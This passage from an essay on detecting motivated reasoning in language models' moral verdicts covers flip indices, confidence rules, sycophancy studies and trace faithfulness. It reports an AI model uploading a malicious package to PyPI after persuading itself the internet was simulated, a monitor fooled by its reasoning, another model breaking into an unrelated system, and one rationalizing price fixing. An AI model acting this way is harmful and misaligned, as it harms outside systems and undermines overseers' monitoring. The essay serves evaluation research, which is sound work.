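- The firm emailed 1,000 former customers and 60 replied. Of those, 48 said they would want to hear about an old billing error. So the firm must tell this customer.

Both surveys have an obvious defect: only 6% of the customers replied. Suppose that, over 100 runs of each version, the assistant mentions the low response rate 70 times when the survey supports telling and 20 times when it supports silence. That gap is 50 percentage points, while chance would typically produce one of about six. The assistant can recognize the defect, so ignorance doesn't explain why it mentions it less often when the survey supports silence.

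The gap might still come from a prior belief, since someone with good reason to expect one result would be suspicious of the other. To separate belief from interest, the evaluator can run both versions again with an insurer paying the refund, because who pays doesn't affect how well 60 replies represent 1,000 customers. If the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, most of it came from the firm's financial interest. If it stays at 50, the assistant may have a settled view about billing errors, and the evaluator should ask whether that view is reasonable.

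Finally, the evaluator can test whether the model allows for its own uneven effort by having it examine the neglected argument as thoroughly as the other one and then give its verdict again. If the verdict changes more often than the noise floor predicts, the original verdict depended on the imbalance. Asking the model generally to be fair is probably not enough. Dorst cites experiments in which telling people to be unbiased or accurate didn't prevent biased assessments, while instructions that got them to examine both sides equally did.

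### Evidence from language models

Some recent experiments have tested models for similar biases, mostly on factual and political questions. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models personas based on political and demographic attributes. The models then judged whether headlines were true and interpreted numerical results about gun control. With a persona, they were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun control results correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. Prompts meant to remove the bias largely failed.

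These tasks have correct answers, so a prior belief is a weaker excuse for errors than in the death penalty experiment. But a model told to be a partisan might be acting the part, just as an assistant told to argue for silence would be acting as an advocate. The results show that an assigned identity can distort how a model handles evidence, but not whether a model with no persona has a side to favour.

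*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on base models and found that the models did not behave as people had. Evaluators should therefore test whether a model shows a human pattern of bias instead of assuming that it does. The models could still be biased in ways that people aren't, for example through sycophancy learned in training.

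Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, kept each text the same and changed only its stated author. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social, political and health topics, under ten descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, all four models agreed less. The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, whose average agreement on international politics was about 24 points lower than with no source.

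In one of the paper's examples, Deepseek Reasoner judged the same statement by different standards depending on its author. It rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person", and explained the rating mainly by the argument's coherence. When the author was "a person from China", it rated the statement 0%, arguing that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle. An evaluator who read only one of these explanations might think it principled. But an author's nationality has no bearing on whether an argument is coherent, although a source can sometimes be a good reason for suspicion, as with the ice cream manufacturers' study.

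None of these three studies measured how hard a model examines the arguments for and against a moral verdict. Edwards and Smith's materials would be a convenient starting point because they already pair short arguments on opposite sides of moral issues. For example, an evaluator could record a model's usual verdict on striking a child, then count its objections to each argument, first with no user opinion in the prompt and then after a parent admits to having done so. Extra objections to the argument against the model's usual verdict would fit Kelly's defence. If the extra objections shifted to whichever argument the parent would dislike, they would depend on the user's approval.

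## Do models' verdicts drift towards convenient answers?

If the printer firm's assistant honestly reconsidered a hundred billing errors, some of its changes of verdict should cost the firm money. For example, it might first conclude that the firm can keep a fee, then notice that the contract promised a refund. If it often changed its verdict, but only in ways that saved the firm money, the money would probably be influencing it. A reader can't detect this from a single trace, because each change might come with a decent argument.

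### Convenient for whom?

A convenient verdict could serve the user, the developer, the task or a tendency the model learned in training, and these often conflict. At the printer firm, "need not tell" suits the owner, who is the user. It also makes the task easier, because the assistant can close the account without writing to anyone. The developer might prefer "must tell", since a news story about its product hiding overcharges would be embarrassing. A model trained to be cautious might lean the same way.

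An evaluator can find somebody who benefits whichever way the verdicts move, so they should write down before the test whose convenience they are testing for and which verdict would suit those people. It isn't always obvious how a user's opinion will affect a model. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, models' moral ratings moved most consistently towards the user's rating when that rating was negative. Strongly positive user ratings had little effect or moved the models' ratings away from the user's.

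The evaluator also has to choose a baseline, and a plain question may not be a neutral one. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the same political questions and varied who was asking. On 500 especially partisan questions, this is how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans:

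| Who is asking | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models what the undescribed person in the first row wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The models may already have been accommodating a progressive audience in that row, so treating it as neutral could exaggerate how much more they accommodate conservatives than progressives.

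There was also less room to move up from 77% than down. In support of this explanation, Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80). This support is weaker than it looks, because there were only six models and the baseline was used to calculate both quantities. A model that happened to score far to the left at first would therefore also seem to move further right.

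### Counting the direction

Once the convenient verdict is fixed, a directional index can summarize the changes. If T is the number of flips towards the convenient verdict and A is the number away from it, then:

Index = (T − A) / (T + A)

The index is 1 if every flip is towards the convenient verdict, 0 if the flips balance, and −1 if every flip is away from it. If the assistant flips 18 times towards saving the firm money and 6 times towards costing it money, the index is (18 − 6)/24, or 0.5. If the flips were independent and equally likely to go either way, the index would typically differ from zero by about 1/√24, or 0.2, so 0.5 would be fairly good evidence of drift.

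The index counts only cases in which the verdict changed. If a model flipped just three times in 10,000 cases, each time towards the convenient answer, its index would be 1 but the flips would hardly matter, so evaluators should report the flip rate next to the index. They also need cases that start from each verdict. An assistant that always starts from "must tell" can only flip towards silence, so if it flips at all, its index will be 1 however honestly it reasons.

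### What honest reflection should do to confidence

A stricter test from probability theory uses the reasoner's confidence as well as its verdicts. A rational thinker's expected confidence after reflection should equal their present confidence, because present confidence already averages over everything they might find, weighted by how likely they think each finding is. If they expected to end up less confident, they would have reason to be less confident now.

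Suppose the assistant is 70% confident that the firm must tell the customer, and that reflection lowers this to 40% in 60% of cases. For the average to stay at 0.7, its confidence in the remaining cases would have to average x, where:

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × x) = 0.7

This gives x = 1.15, which is impossible because confidence can't exceed 1. Even if the assistant became completely certain in all the other cases, its confidence could fall to 40% in no more than half of cases. If this happens more often, the assistant either started out too confident or is losing confidence for bad reasons.

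The rule constrains the average change, not the number of changes in each direction. Someone who is 90% confident in a view might become certain of it four times out of five and fall to 50% the fifth time, which keeps the average at 90%: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. Most of their changes would favour their original view, even though they would be reasoning properly.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) based a test of models on this rule, which mathematicians call the martingale property. A second model read each reasoning trace and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim at each step. The score is the slope of a line that uses the starting rating to predict how much the rating will change, and under the rule it should be zero. A slope of 0.1 means that if one answer is rated 0.5 higher than another at the start, its predicted change at the next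 step is 0.05 higher.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and type of question, meaning that the models tended to become more committed to whichever side they first favoured. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for value-laden questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Instructions to think critically barely reduced it. Random errors in the starting ratings would push the slope down, so they can't explain why it was positive.

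However, this test could miss a drift towards convenient verdicts. If every answer moved 0.1 towards the convenient verdict regardless of where it started, the slope would be zero and the drift would appear only in the line's intercept. To detect it, an evaluator should check whether confidence in the convenient verdict rises on average.

### Reasoners who haven't finished thinking

The rule assumes that thinkers already know everything their beliefs imply, and neither people nor models do. The printer firm's assistant might have the whole account in its prompt but not yet have added up the entries. Adding them up would change its confidence without any new information, and an observer who had already done the sum could predict the change. A predictable change in one case therefore doesn't prove bias.

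The rule is more useful over many cases. If the assistant's first answers regularly turn out too strict, its developers can see this in the record and correct for it. But they may not be able to tell from the record whether the first answers or the later ones are at fault. For example, training might have made the assistant so cautious that it reported even trivial errors, and reflection corrected this and happened to save the firm money.

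An evaluator could separate these explanations by adding cases in which the firm undercharged a customer by $400 and is deciding whether to claim the money. If reflection makes the assistant more relaxed about old errors in general, it should also become more willing to let these undercharges go. If it forgives old errors only when the firm gains, excess caution doesn't explain the drift.

### Clearing the person who asks

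The largest set of directional results comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose edits to Reddit posts changed many verdicts. In another part of the study, they kept the text of each post the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. They compared each model's usual answers on 1,200 edited and unedited posts with its answers under three variations. One asked for an explanation before the verdict, another moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, and the third removed the instructions so that the model could give any advice.

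The narrator is also the user, so clearing the narrator is the convenient verdict. The models switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times, and the other way 395 times. The index is therefore 1,320/2,110, or about 0.63. It is 0.77 for free advice alone and 0.52 for the other two variations together.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of posts from each of four verdict categories, two of which blamed the narrator, although most verdicts in the full collection cleared the narrator. This kind of sampling can create drift from chance alone, so the result may not show favouritism.

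Suppose a model clears the narrator in 800 posts and blames them in 200. On a second run of the same question, 40 verdicts change in each direction, so there is no drift. The changes affect 5% of the cleared posts but 20% of the blamed ones. An evaluator who picked 100 posts of each kind would therefore expect 5 changes towards blame and 20 towards clearing, which gives an index of 0.6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens here because the evaluator's sample over-represents blamed posts, many of which the model blamed only by chance.

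Regression to the mean probably explains part of the result but not most of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected posts using only GPT-4.1's verdicts, so chance should have changed the other three models' verdicts about equally in both directions. GPT-4.1 made about a quarter of all flips on unedited posts. If it also made a quarter of the flips between blaming and clearing the narrator, and all of those cleared the narrator, the index would be only about 0.25, assuming the other models' flips balanced out. Asking the original question again about the same 1,200 posts would show how much of the drift is due to chance.

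Under free advice, the models' verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, but many responses gave no verdict at all (21% on unedited posts). Someone who asks for advice may be helped more by a suggestion for repairing a friendship than by a verdict on who was to blame. A model that gives no verdict hasn't decided that the narrator did nothing wrong, although a narrator who was at fault might think it had.

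The models didn't favour the narrator under every kind of change either, since edits to the posts themselves flipped more verdicts towards blame than away from it. The drift seems to depend on what the model is asked to do, and a general tendency to please users doesn't explain all of it.

### Does checking help?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on these posts. When the models flipped, they cleared the narrator 48 times and blamed the narrator 38 times, which gives an index of 0.12. With so few flips, chance alone would typically produce an index of about 0.11, so this is no evidence of drift, though a moderate drift could have gone unnoticed.

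Traces were available for three of the models, 9,831 in all. Another model searched each trace for checking, such as testing the conclusion against the facts, reconsidering a first leaning or trying another interpretation. It found checking in 45.8% of the traces. The verdicts on a post agreed 37.9% of the time when its traces contained checking under all three ways of asking, and 76.2% of the time when none of its traces contained any.

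When one model checked its reasoning about a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that difficult posts cause both the checking and the instability. The instability therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts worse. But checking evidently didn't make the verdicts on those posts stable either. One model, QwQ-32B, often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling on a consistent conclusion. An evaluator who counted such phrases as evidence of honest reconsideration would give the model too much credit.

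### Siding with whoever is speaking

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. This could reflect more permissive standards rather than favouritism. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by presenting both sides of the same quarrel.

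Researchers started with 1,591 Reddit posts whose narrators had been judged not in the wrong by readers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse her mother help after an insult, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter "young and stupid". Models had to label the narrator of each version as either in the wrong or not. GPT-4o cleared both women, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

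On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. By the forum's definitions this is a contradiction, since clearing the narrator means blaming the other person. But a model that took the labels more loosely might think that neither person had behaved terribly. To rule out general leniency, an evaluator could have an outsider tell the same story. If the models blame the mother when a neighbour describes the quarrel but clear her when she describes it herself, they are probably responding to who is speaking. The neighbour's account would need to include the same facts, because a wrongdoer's version may contain real excuses.

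Cheng and colleagues also found that the human rankings of answers developers use in training rewarded the flattering behaviours that *ELEPHANT* measures. These rankings are a likely source of the tendency, because training on them can teach a model to give answers that suit the user.

More recent results vary widely between systems. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, sided with both parties less often. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer models through their public websites and through the direct connections that developers use. DeepSeek's model cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the direct connection but in only 43.0% on its website. ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often on its website. Companies can add instructions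 and other features to their websites, so a test through one route may be a poor guide to the verdicts people get through the other.

### Believing what allows the task to continue

A model can also reach a convenient moral verdict through a convenient belief about the facts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

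Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious program to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. In its trace, it recognized that doing this to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay". It then concluded that the internet around it was probably simulated and uploaded the program, which 15 outside systems installed. The model kept its moral principle but adopted a belief about its situation that made the act seem permissible.

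Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the original model clearly reached that conclusion in its trace for only about 1%. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the original model had been told it was offline and so had some reason to interpret ambiguous signs that way.

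The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the program, that figure was near zero, although most of the evidence it had seen in between suggested that it was on the real internet.

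When the model did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases the model switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, the question led it to lower its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 1–2% or less. The question contained no evidence about whether the target was real, so it gave the model no reason to become more certain. Becoming more certain anyway comes close to directly violating the rule on expected confidence.

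The stated belief also influenced the model's actions less than the trace suggested. When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the permitted systems in about 45% of runs. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

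One innocent explanation is habit. Many of the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, so a model might assume that a task is simulated whenever it is unsure. But a second incident suggests that pressure to finish the task also contributed. An internal research model lost access to its target, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system. When Anthropic reran the episode with permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every run within four turns of losing the target. An evaluator could separate habit from convenience more cleanly by setting a task that the model can complete only if a website is real. A model with a fixed habit would still call the site simulated, while one that favours finishing would be more likely to call it real.

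Biased reasoning of this kind can also mislead other systems. A monitoring model flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning trace, but only about 1% when it could read the trace, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real.

Anthropic has since measured less of this bias in newer models. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 had a median score of 4 in 12 simulated scenarios, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both had a median of 1. Training an experimental version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that teach appropriate limits also lowered its scores. Some of these tasks were impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The drift therefore isn't an inevitable result of long reasoning.

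### When the developer or the model has a stake

These experiments provide much less evidence about the developer's interests or the model's own. Anthropic did find that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests the audience affected what the model admitted, but not that it was protecting itself. The same assessment mentions that another model, Claude Fable 5, rationalized fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, but the gain went to the business it was running.

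An evaluator could test for loyalty to a developer by describing the same security failure in two versions, one naming Anthropic and the other OpenAI, and asking whether the company must tell its customers. Claude and GPT models would judge both versions, first immediately and then after reasoning. If all the models became more lenient towards Anthropic after reasoning, they might have learned something relevant about the company. Shared knowledge about the companies could not easily explain the shift if each model became more lenient towards its own developer.

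## Does a verdict that survives further reflection count as genuine?

A person who suspects that they have talked themselves into something can wait a day and think again. Good reasons should still seem good the next day, while an excuse should look weaker once the person no longer wants what it excuses. By this standard, the printer firm's assistant reconsidered honestly if it still concludes "need not tell" after reflecting further or learning more. How strongly that would support its honesty depends on what changes between the two judgments.

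### Judgment under temptation

The philosopher Richard Holton gives a reason to expect excuses to fade. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he argues that temptation can corrupt a person's judgment. They do what they think best at the time, but would not have thought it best "in a cooler moment". People more often think of temptation as making someone do what they know they shouldn't. Holton's main example of corrupted judgment is a smoker who wants to quit but prefers to smoke each cigarette that comes along, since one more will do little harm. Away from cigarettes, the smoker prefers quitting again.

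Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, sets out Holton's explanation. People often foresee that they will give in, and they don't want to believe that smoking is a mistake while expecting to smoke. They can easily avoid this by deciding that smoking isn't a mistake, which lets them make sense of what they are about to do even though they have learned nothing new about cigarettes.

Holton's remedy is a resolution, which combines an intention to quit with an intention not to let anything deflect the first. Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes the habit behind it as not reconsidering unless you get new, relevant information. This habit distinguishes the two printer firm traces well. The April credit was new information to the assistant, but it could have known from the start that the customer was leaving and had never complained.

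People can change their minds for good reasons without new information, for instance by noticing what follows from facts they already had. Holton accepts that sticking to a resolution can be mere stubbornness. He also excuses people who drop a resolution because they now think it rested on a false premise, unless that thought was "simply a rationalization triggered by the desires" they had resolved to resist. His account therefore relies on the distinction between reconsideration and rationalization and can't be used to define it.

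Liberman objects that whatever tempts someone to give up the first intention will tempt them equally to give up the intention not to reconsider. Telling the assistant to reopen verdicts only for new, relevant facts would have a similar weakness, because the assistant would have to decide which facts were relevant, and the firm's interest could distort that decision too. It would be safer to ask a separate copy which facts would justify silence, without telling it who gains, and to write the list down before the assistant sees the account.

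### What would a better-informed self conclude?

Ideal-advisor theories take the idea of a cooler moment much further. On these theories, what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of them would want. In the philosopher Dale Dorsey's description, that version might have full information or full experience.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a broad version of this view, on which things are valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value them. Two of his examples show the view's appeal. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject that passion if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend. Denny is about to buy a grand piano instead of giving $10,000 to a charity that would save several lives with it, but would choose differently if he imagined those lives vividly. In both cases the later judgment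 seems better than the earlier one.

Whether a verdict survives reflection may depend on the path that reflection takes. A person might come to value different things depending on the order in which they read the same books. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but would regard it as an insight afterward. Either view could survive a great deal of further thought.

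People's approval of how they reached their values doesn't help much either. Someone brainwashed to care only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to care about paperclips. Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop idealizing. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, one can ask why it isn't a hundred copies. He allows that many ways of idealizing might lead to roughly the same conclusions, which would make their agreement worth something. But he thinks people ultimately have to choose which processes to trust, because no hypothetical self can make that choice for them.

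These theories mainly concern what is valuable for a particular person, and few people would say that a customer's claim to $400 depends on what an idealized owner of the printer firm would want. Someone who thinks moral truths don't depend on anyone's wishes can still treat reflection as evidence about them. But reflection can still take different paths, and an evaluator who lets the assistant think for longer learns where only one of them leads. Presenting the same considerations in several orders, each in its own conversation, would be more informative. If the final verdict depends on the order, there is no single answer to what the assistant would conclude on reflection.

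### Five ways to test whether a verdict lasts

Asking a model the same question again measures how random its answers are. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers to identical moral questions collected days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 97.5% and a third model, Luna, 85.6%. A low figure means that a single verdict is a poor guide to the model's usual one, but a high figure doesn't rule out a bias that is present every time. Although the Claude models rarely changed their answers, the measured size of their bias depended on how the researchers reworded the questions.

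Asking again in a fresh conversation, without the earlier trace, shows whether the verdict depends on what the model has already written. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models received advice after answering a question. They changed their answer 33.2% of the time when they couldn't see it, but only 17.2% of the time when they could. The experiment tested whether models were merely copying their earlier answer, and copying didn't explain the difference. An assistant that stands by "need not tell" in the same conversation may therefore be doing so partly because it can see its earlier answer.

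Reversing the order of the options shows whether a model favours the first or last option. If the assistant chooses "need not tell" only when the prompt lists it first, its reasons had little to do with the choice. If the assistant chooses it in both orders, the evaluator can rule out only that influence.

**Presenting the strongest counterargument** tests whether a verdict lasted only because the model hadn't met a good objection. The result is hard to interpret because models also change their answers in response to bad arguments. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones, and found that models were more likely to change their answers on moral disputes than on mathematics.

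Models also differ greatly in how easily they yield. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday quarrels from Reddit. In one pairing, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its first verdict in 41.2% of debates, while its opponent did so in 0.6%. The opponent may have argued better, but such a large gap suggests that the models also differed in how readily they yield to any argument. An evaluator should measure how often a model yields to flawed arguments before treating its resistance to a good one as a sign of conviction.

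**Removing the incentive** tests most directly for rationalization, because the incentive is what is suspected of steering the search for reasons. In the other four tests, the firm still saves $400 by staying silent. An assistant that always sided with the firm's finances could repeat its verdict in a fresh conversation, give it in either order and resist every objection. Its verdict would change only if an insurer paid the refund.

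The evaluator has to choose an incentive that has no bearing on which verdict is right. If a refund would bankrupt the firm, for example, the cost might affect what the firm ought to do, so removing it would take away a relevant reason as well as a temptation.

A verdict can pass one of these tests and fail another. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited Reddit posts, 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdict under trivial changes but not when the point of view changed.

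### Removing an incentive too late

An experiment on financial advice shows why the timing matters. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) asked people to recommend one of three risky investments to a less informed client. Option A was so risky that few people would want it. One group of advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending it, and more than half recommended it. Almost nobody did in the control group, which had no bonus.

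The advisers then chose an investment for themselves, with no bonus for anyone. Slightly under 10% of the control group chose option A, while those who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to choose it. Finally, all of them advised a second client, again without a bonus. The control group still almost never recommended option A, but the other group recommended it in 30% of cases.

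Among advisers with the bonus, recommendations of option A fell from over half to 30% when the bonus ended. The control group shows that nearly all of the remaining 30% came from the bonus too. Without that comparison, Chen and Gesche might have taken it for honest opinion. Chen and Gesche argue that changing course would have forced these advisers to admit that money had influenced them, so some came to believe that option A was better. The advisers' choices for themselves support this, since nobody was paying them to take the risk.

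People's assessments can also shift to fit a conclusion without a bribe. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2004) had students rate individual arguments before and after they read a complex legal case in which the arguments conflicted. Their ratings became more coherent, even when the researchers told them to delay their decision. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, found that after people chose between two snacks, their ratings moved further apart in favour of the chosen one and their confidence rose. Growing confidence after a verdict is therefore poor evidence of whether the verdict was sound or an excuse.

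The control group is easy to supply for a language model. The evaluator should start a new conversation in which the insurer was always going to pay. Telling the assistant halfway through a conversation that the insurer will pay after all would recreate the conditions of the advisers' second recommendation, because the old verdict and its excuses would still be in the conversation.

### A model that learned to argue well

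*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides strong evidence that a model's consistency can improve without its moral judgment improving, so developers who train for consistency may not get better judgment. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with 4.5 billion effective parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), by rewarding good moral arguments.

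The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted each conflict and translated its two duties into logical formulas. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight answers from each of five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It then judged its own answers, comparing every pair in both orders, and the training rewarded the answers that won.

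The untrained model judged arguments reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it reached a consistent preference, and 93.3% of the time when the human preference was strongest. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the trained model on new material. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen to encourage better answers.

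| Result | Original model | After training | Original model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test |

Training more than halved the flips on ambiguous dilemmas and made the model sound more certain. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, and the share of indirect replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Yet the model sided with narrators almost as often as before, and it became more likely to accept the assumptions in a user's question. If the printer firm's owner asked how to close an account without confusing the customer, such a model might assume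 that a message would confuse her.

Some of these measurements are weaker than others. Choosing a fable's moral from five options tests reading comprehension as well as moral judgment. The models scored their own acceptance of framing, and when a larger model judged it instead, the figure before training was 54.3% rather than 5.2%, though it still rose after training. The answers were partly random, so some of the original flips may have been noise, and training may have made the model more decided without making it less sensitive to order. The experiments also used only one small model and one training run per method. However, two variations on the training produced the same pattern of fewer flips but no less sycophancy.

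De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premises available, which are the ones in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but the results with worked examples fit it. Even four randomly chosen examples cut flips to 4.3%, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%.

The experiment shows that a lower flip rate is a poor sign of better judgment. A model that always took the user's side would never flip when the options changed places. The trained model's consistency also didn't carry over to a closely related task. When it compared two arguments written by people, its preference flipped with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The training rewarded argument quality and not consistency itself, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded consistency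 directly.

### Stable excuses and fragile good reasons

Stability can be a misleading test of rationalization. A rationalization lasts once it has settled, as it did for many of the advisers, while a sound change of verdict may not last if the question is so close that a small difference between runs can change the answer.

A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose the assistant's considerations add up to a score, and the assistant concludes "need not tell" when the score is above zero. Each run adds random noise to the score, with a standard deviation of 1.

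In a close case, the customer has asked the firm not to contact her again. Her request is relevant, and it raises the average score from −0.25 to 0.25, so the share of "need not tell" verdicts rises from 40% to 60%. In another case, the customer has made no such request, but the firm's gain raises the average score from −1 to 2, so the share rises from 16% to 98%.

Two runs of the close case will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while two runs of the distorted case will agree about 96% of the time. Stability depends on how far the score is from zero, regardless of what moved it there, so an evaluator who trusted the more stable verdict would choose the wrong one.

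In the close case, the evaluator can still detect the good reason by comparing runs with and without the request. With 100 runs of each, chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is fairly good evidence that the request mattered.

### How much weight should stability get?

A defender of the criterion can reply that sound judgments survive when the conditions for reflection improve. For example, Holton's cooler moment is free of the temptation, and ideal advisors know more than the people they advise. Repeating a question in the same conditions brings no such improvement, so the defender can agree that mere persistence is not enough.

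This is a good reply, and it suggests a workable rule: a test deserves weight to the extent that a sound change is more likely to pass it than a rationalization is. Suppose an evaluator thinks the two are equally likely at first. With invented but plausible pass rates, the results would change the probability that the verdict change was sound as follows:

| Test | Sound change passes | Rationalization passes | Probability sound after a pass | Probability sound after a failure |
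|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong counterargument | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| New conversation, no incentive | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| New conversation, no incentive, close question | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

The evaluator can't learn whether a verdict is sound by asking again here, however often the verdict repeats. Asking again is still useful because it shows how close the question is, which affects how seriously to take a failure on other tests. Failing the incentive test, for example, is much weaker evidence of rationalization on a close question than on an easy one.

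Evaluators can replace the invented rates with measured ones by building cases where they know what changed the verdict. They could add a genuine credit to some accounts and only a financial incentive to others, then record how often the changed verdicts survive each test.

Even the incentive test can miss a distortion present in both versions. If training taught the assistant to close accounts with as little work as possible, it might conclude "need not tell" no matter who pays the refund. To find that influence, the evaluator would have to change which verdict takes less work, for example by having the system send the notice automatically unless the assistant files a form explaining why the customer shouldn't get one.

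## Can a model's reasoning trace show why it changed its verdict?

The second trace at the printer firm could mislead a reader by misreporting how the assistant reached its verdict. It could also mislead by accurately reporting excuses that did produce the verdict, if the assistant settled on them because they served the firm's interest.

Howe and Carroll (2025) draw the same distinction in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They define motivated reasoning as working towards an outcome the reasoner already has in mind, for example by emphasizing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. A trace could record such reasoning faithfully and still mislead readers.

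Either failure is easy to miss. If the trace misreports the reasoning, it omits the real cause but still seems complete. If the trace is faithful but the reasoning was biased, every line influenced the verdict as it appears to, but the trace lacks the objections the assistant would have raised if someone else had been paying. Making traces perfectly faithful would therefore fix only the first failure.

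### The same question with and without a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for influences that traces leave out, using multiple-choice questions. They gave three small models each question on its own, and again with a hint that favoured one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer presented as the model's own, or a formatting tag that marked an option as correct. They then sorted the answers:

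- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted option.
- Resistant: the hint favours a different option, but the model keeps its original answer.
- Aligned: the model picks the hinted option with or without the hint.

A motivated answer and an aligned one can look identical, since both end at the hinted option and the trace may never mention the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to tell them apart with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on answers they had already sorted, kept only cases whose traces didn't mention the hint, and tested the probes on new questions. For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read each whole trace and judged whether the hint had driven the answer.

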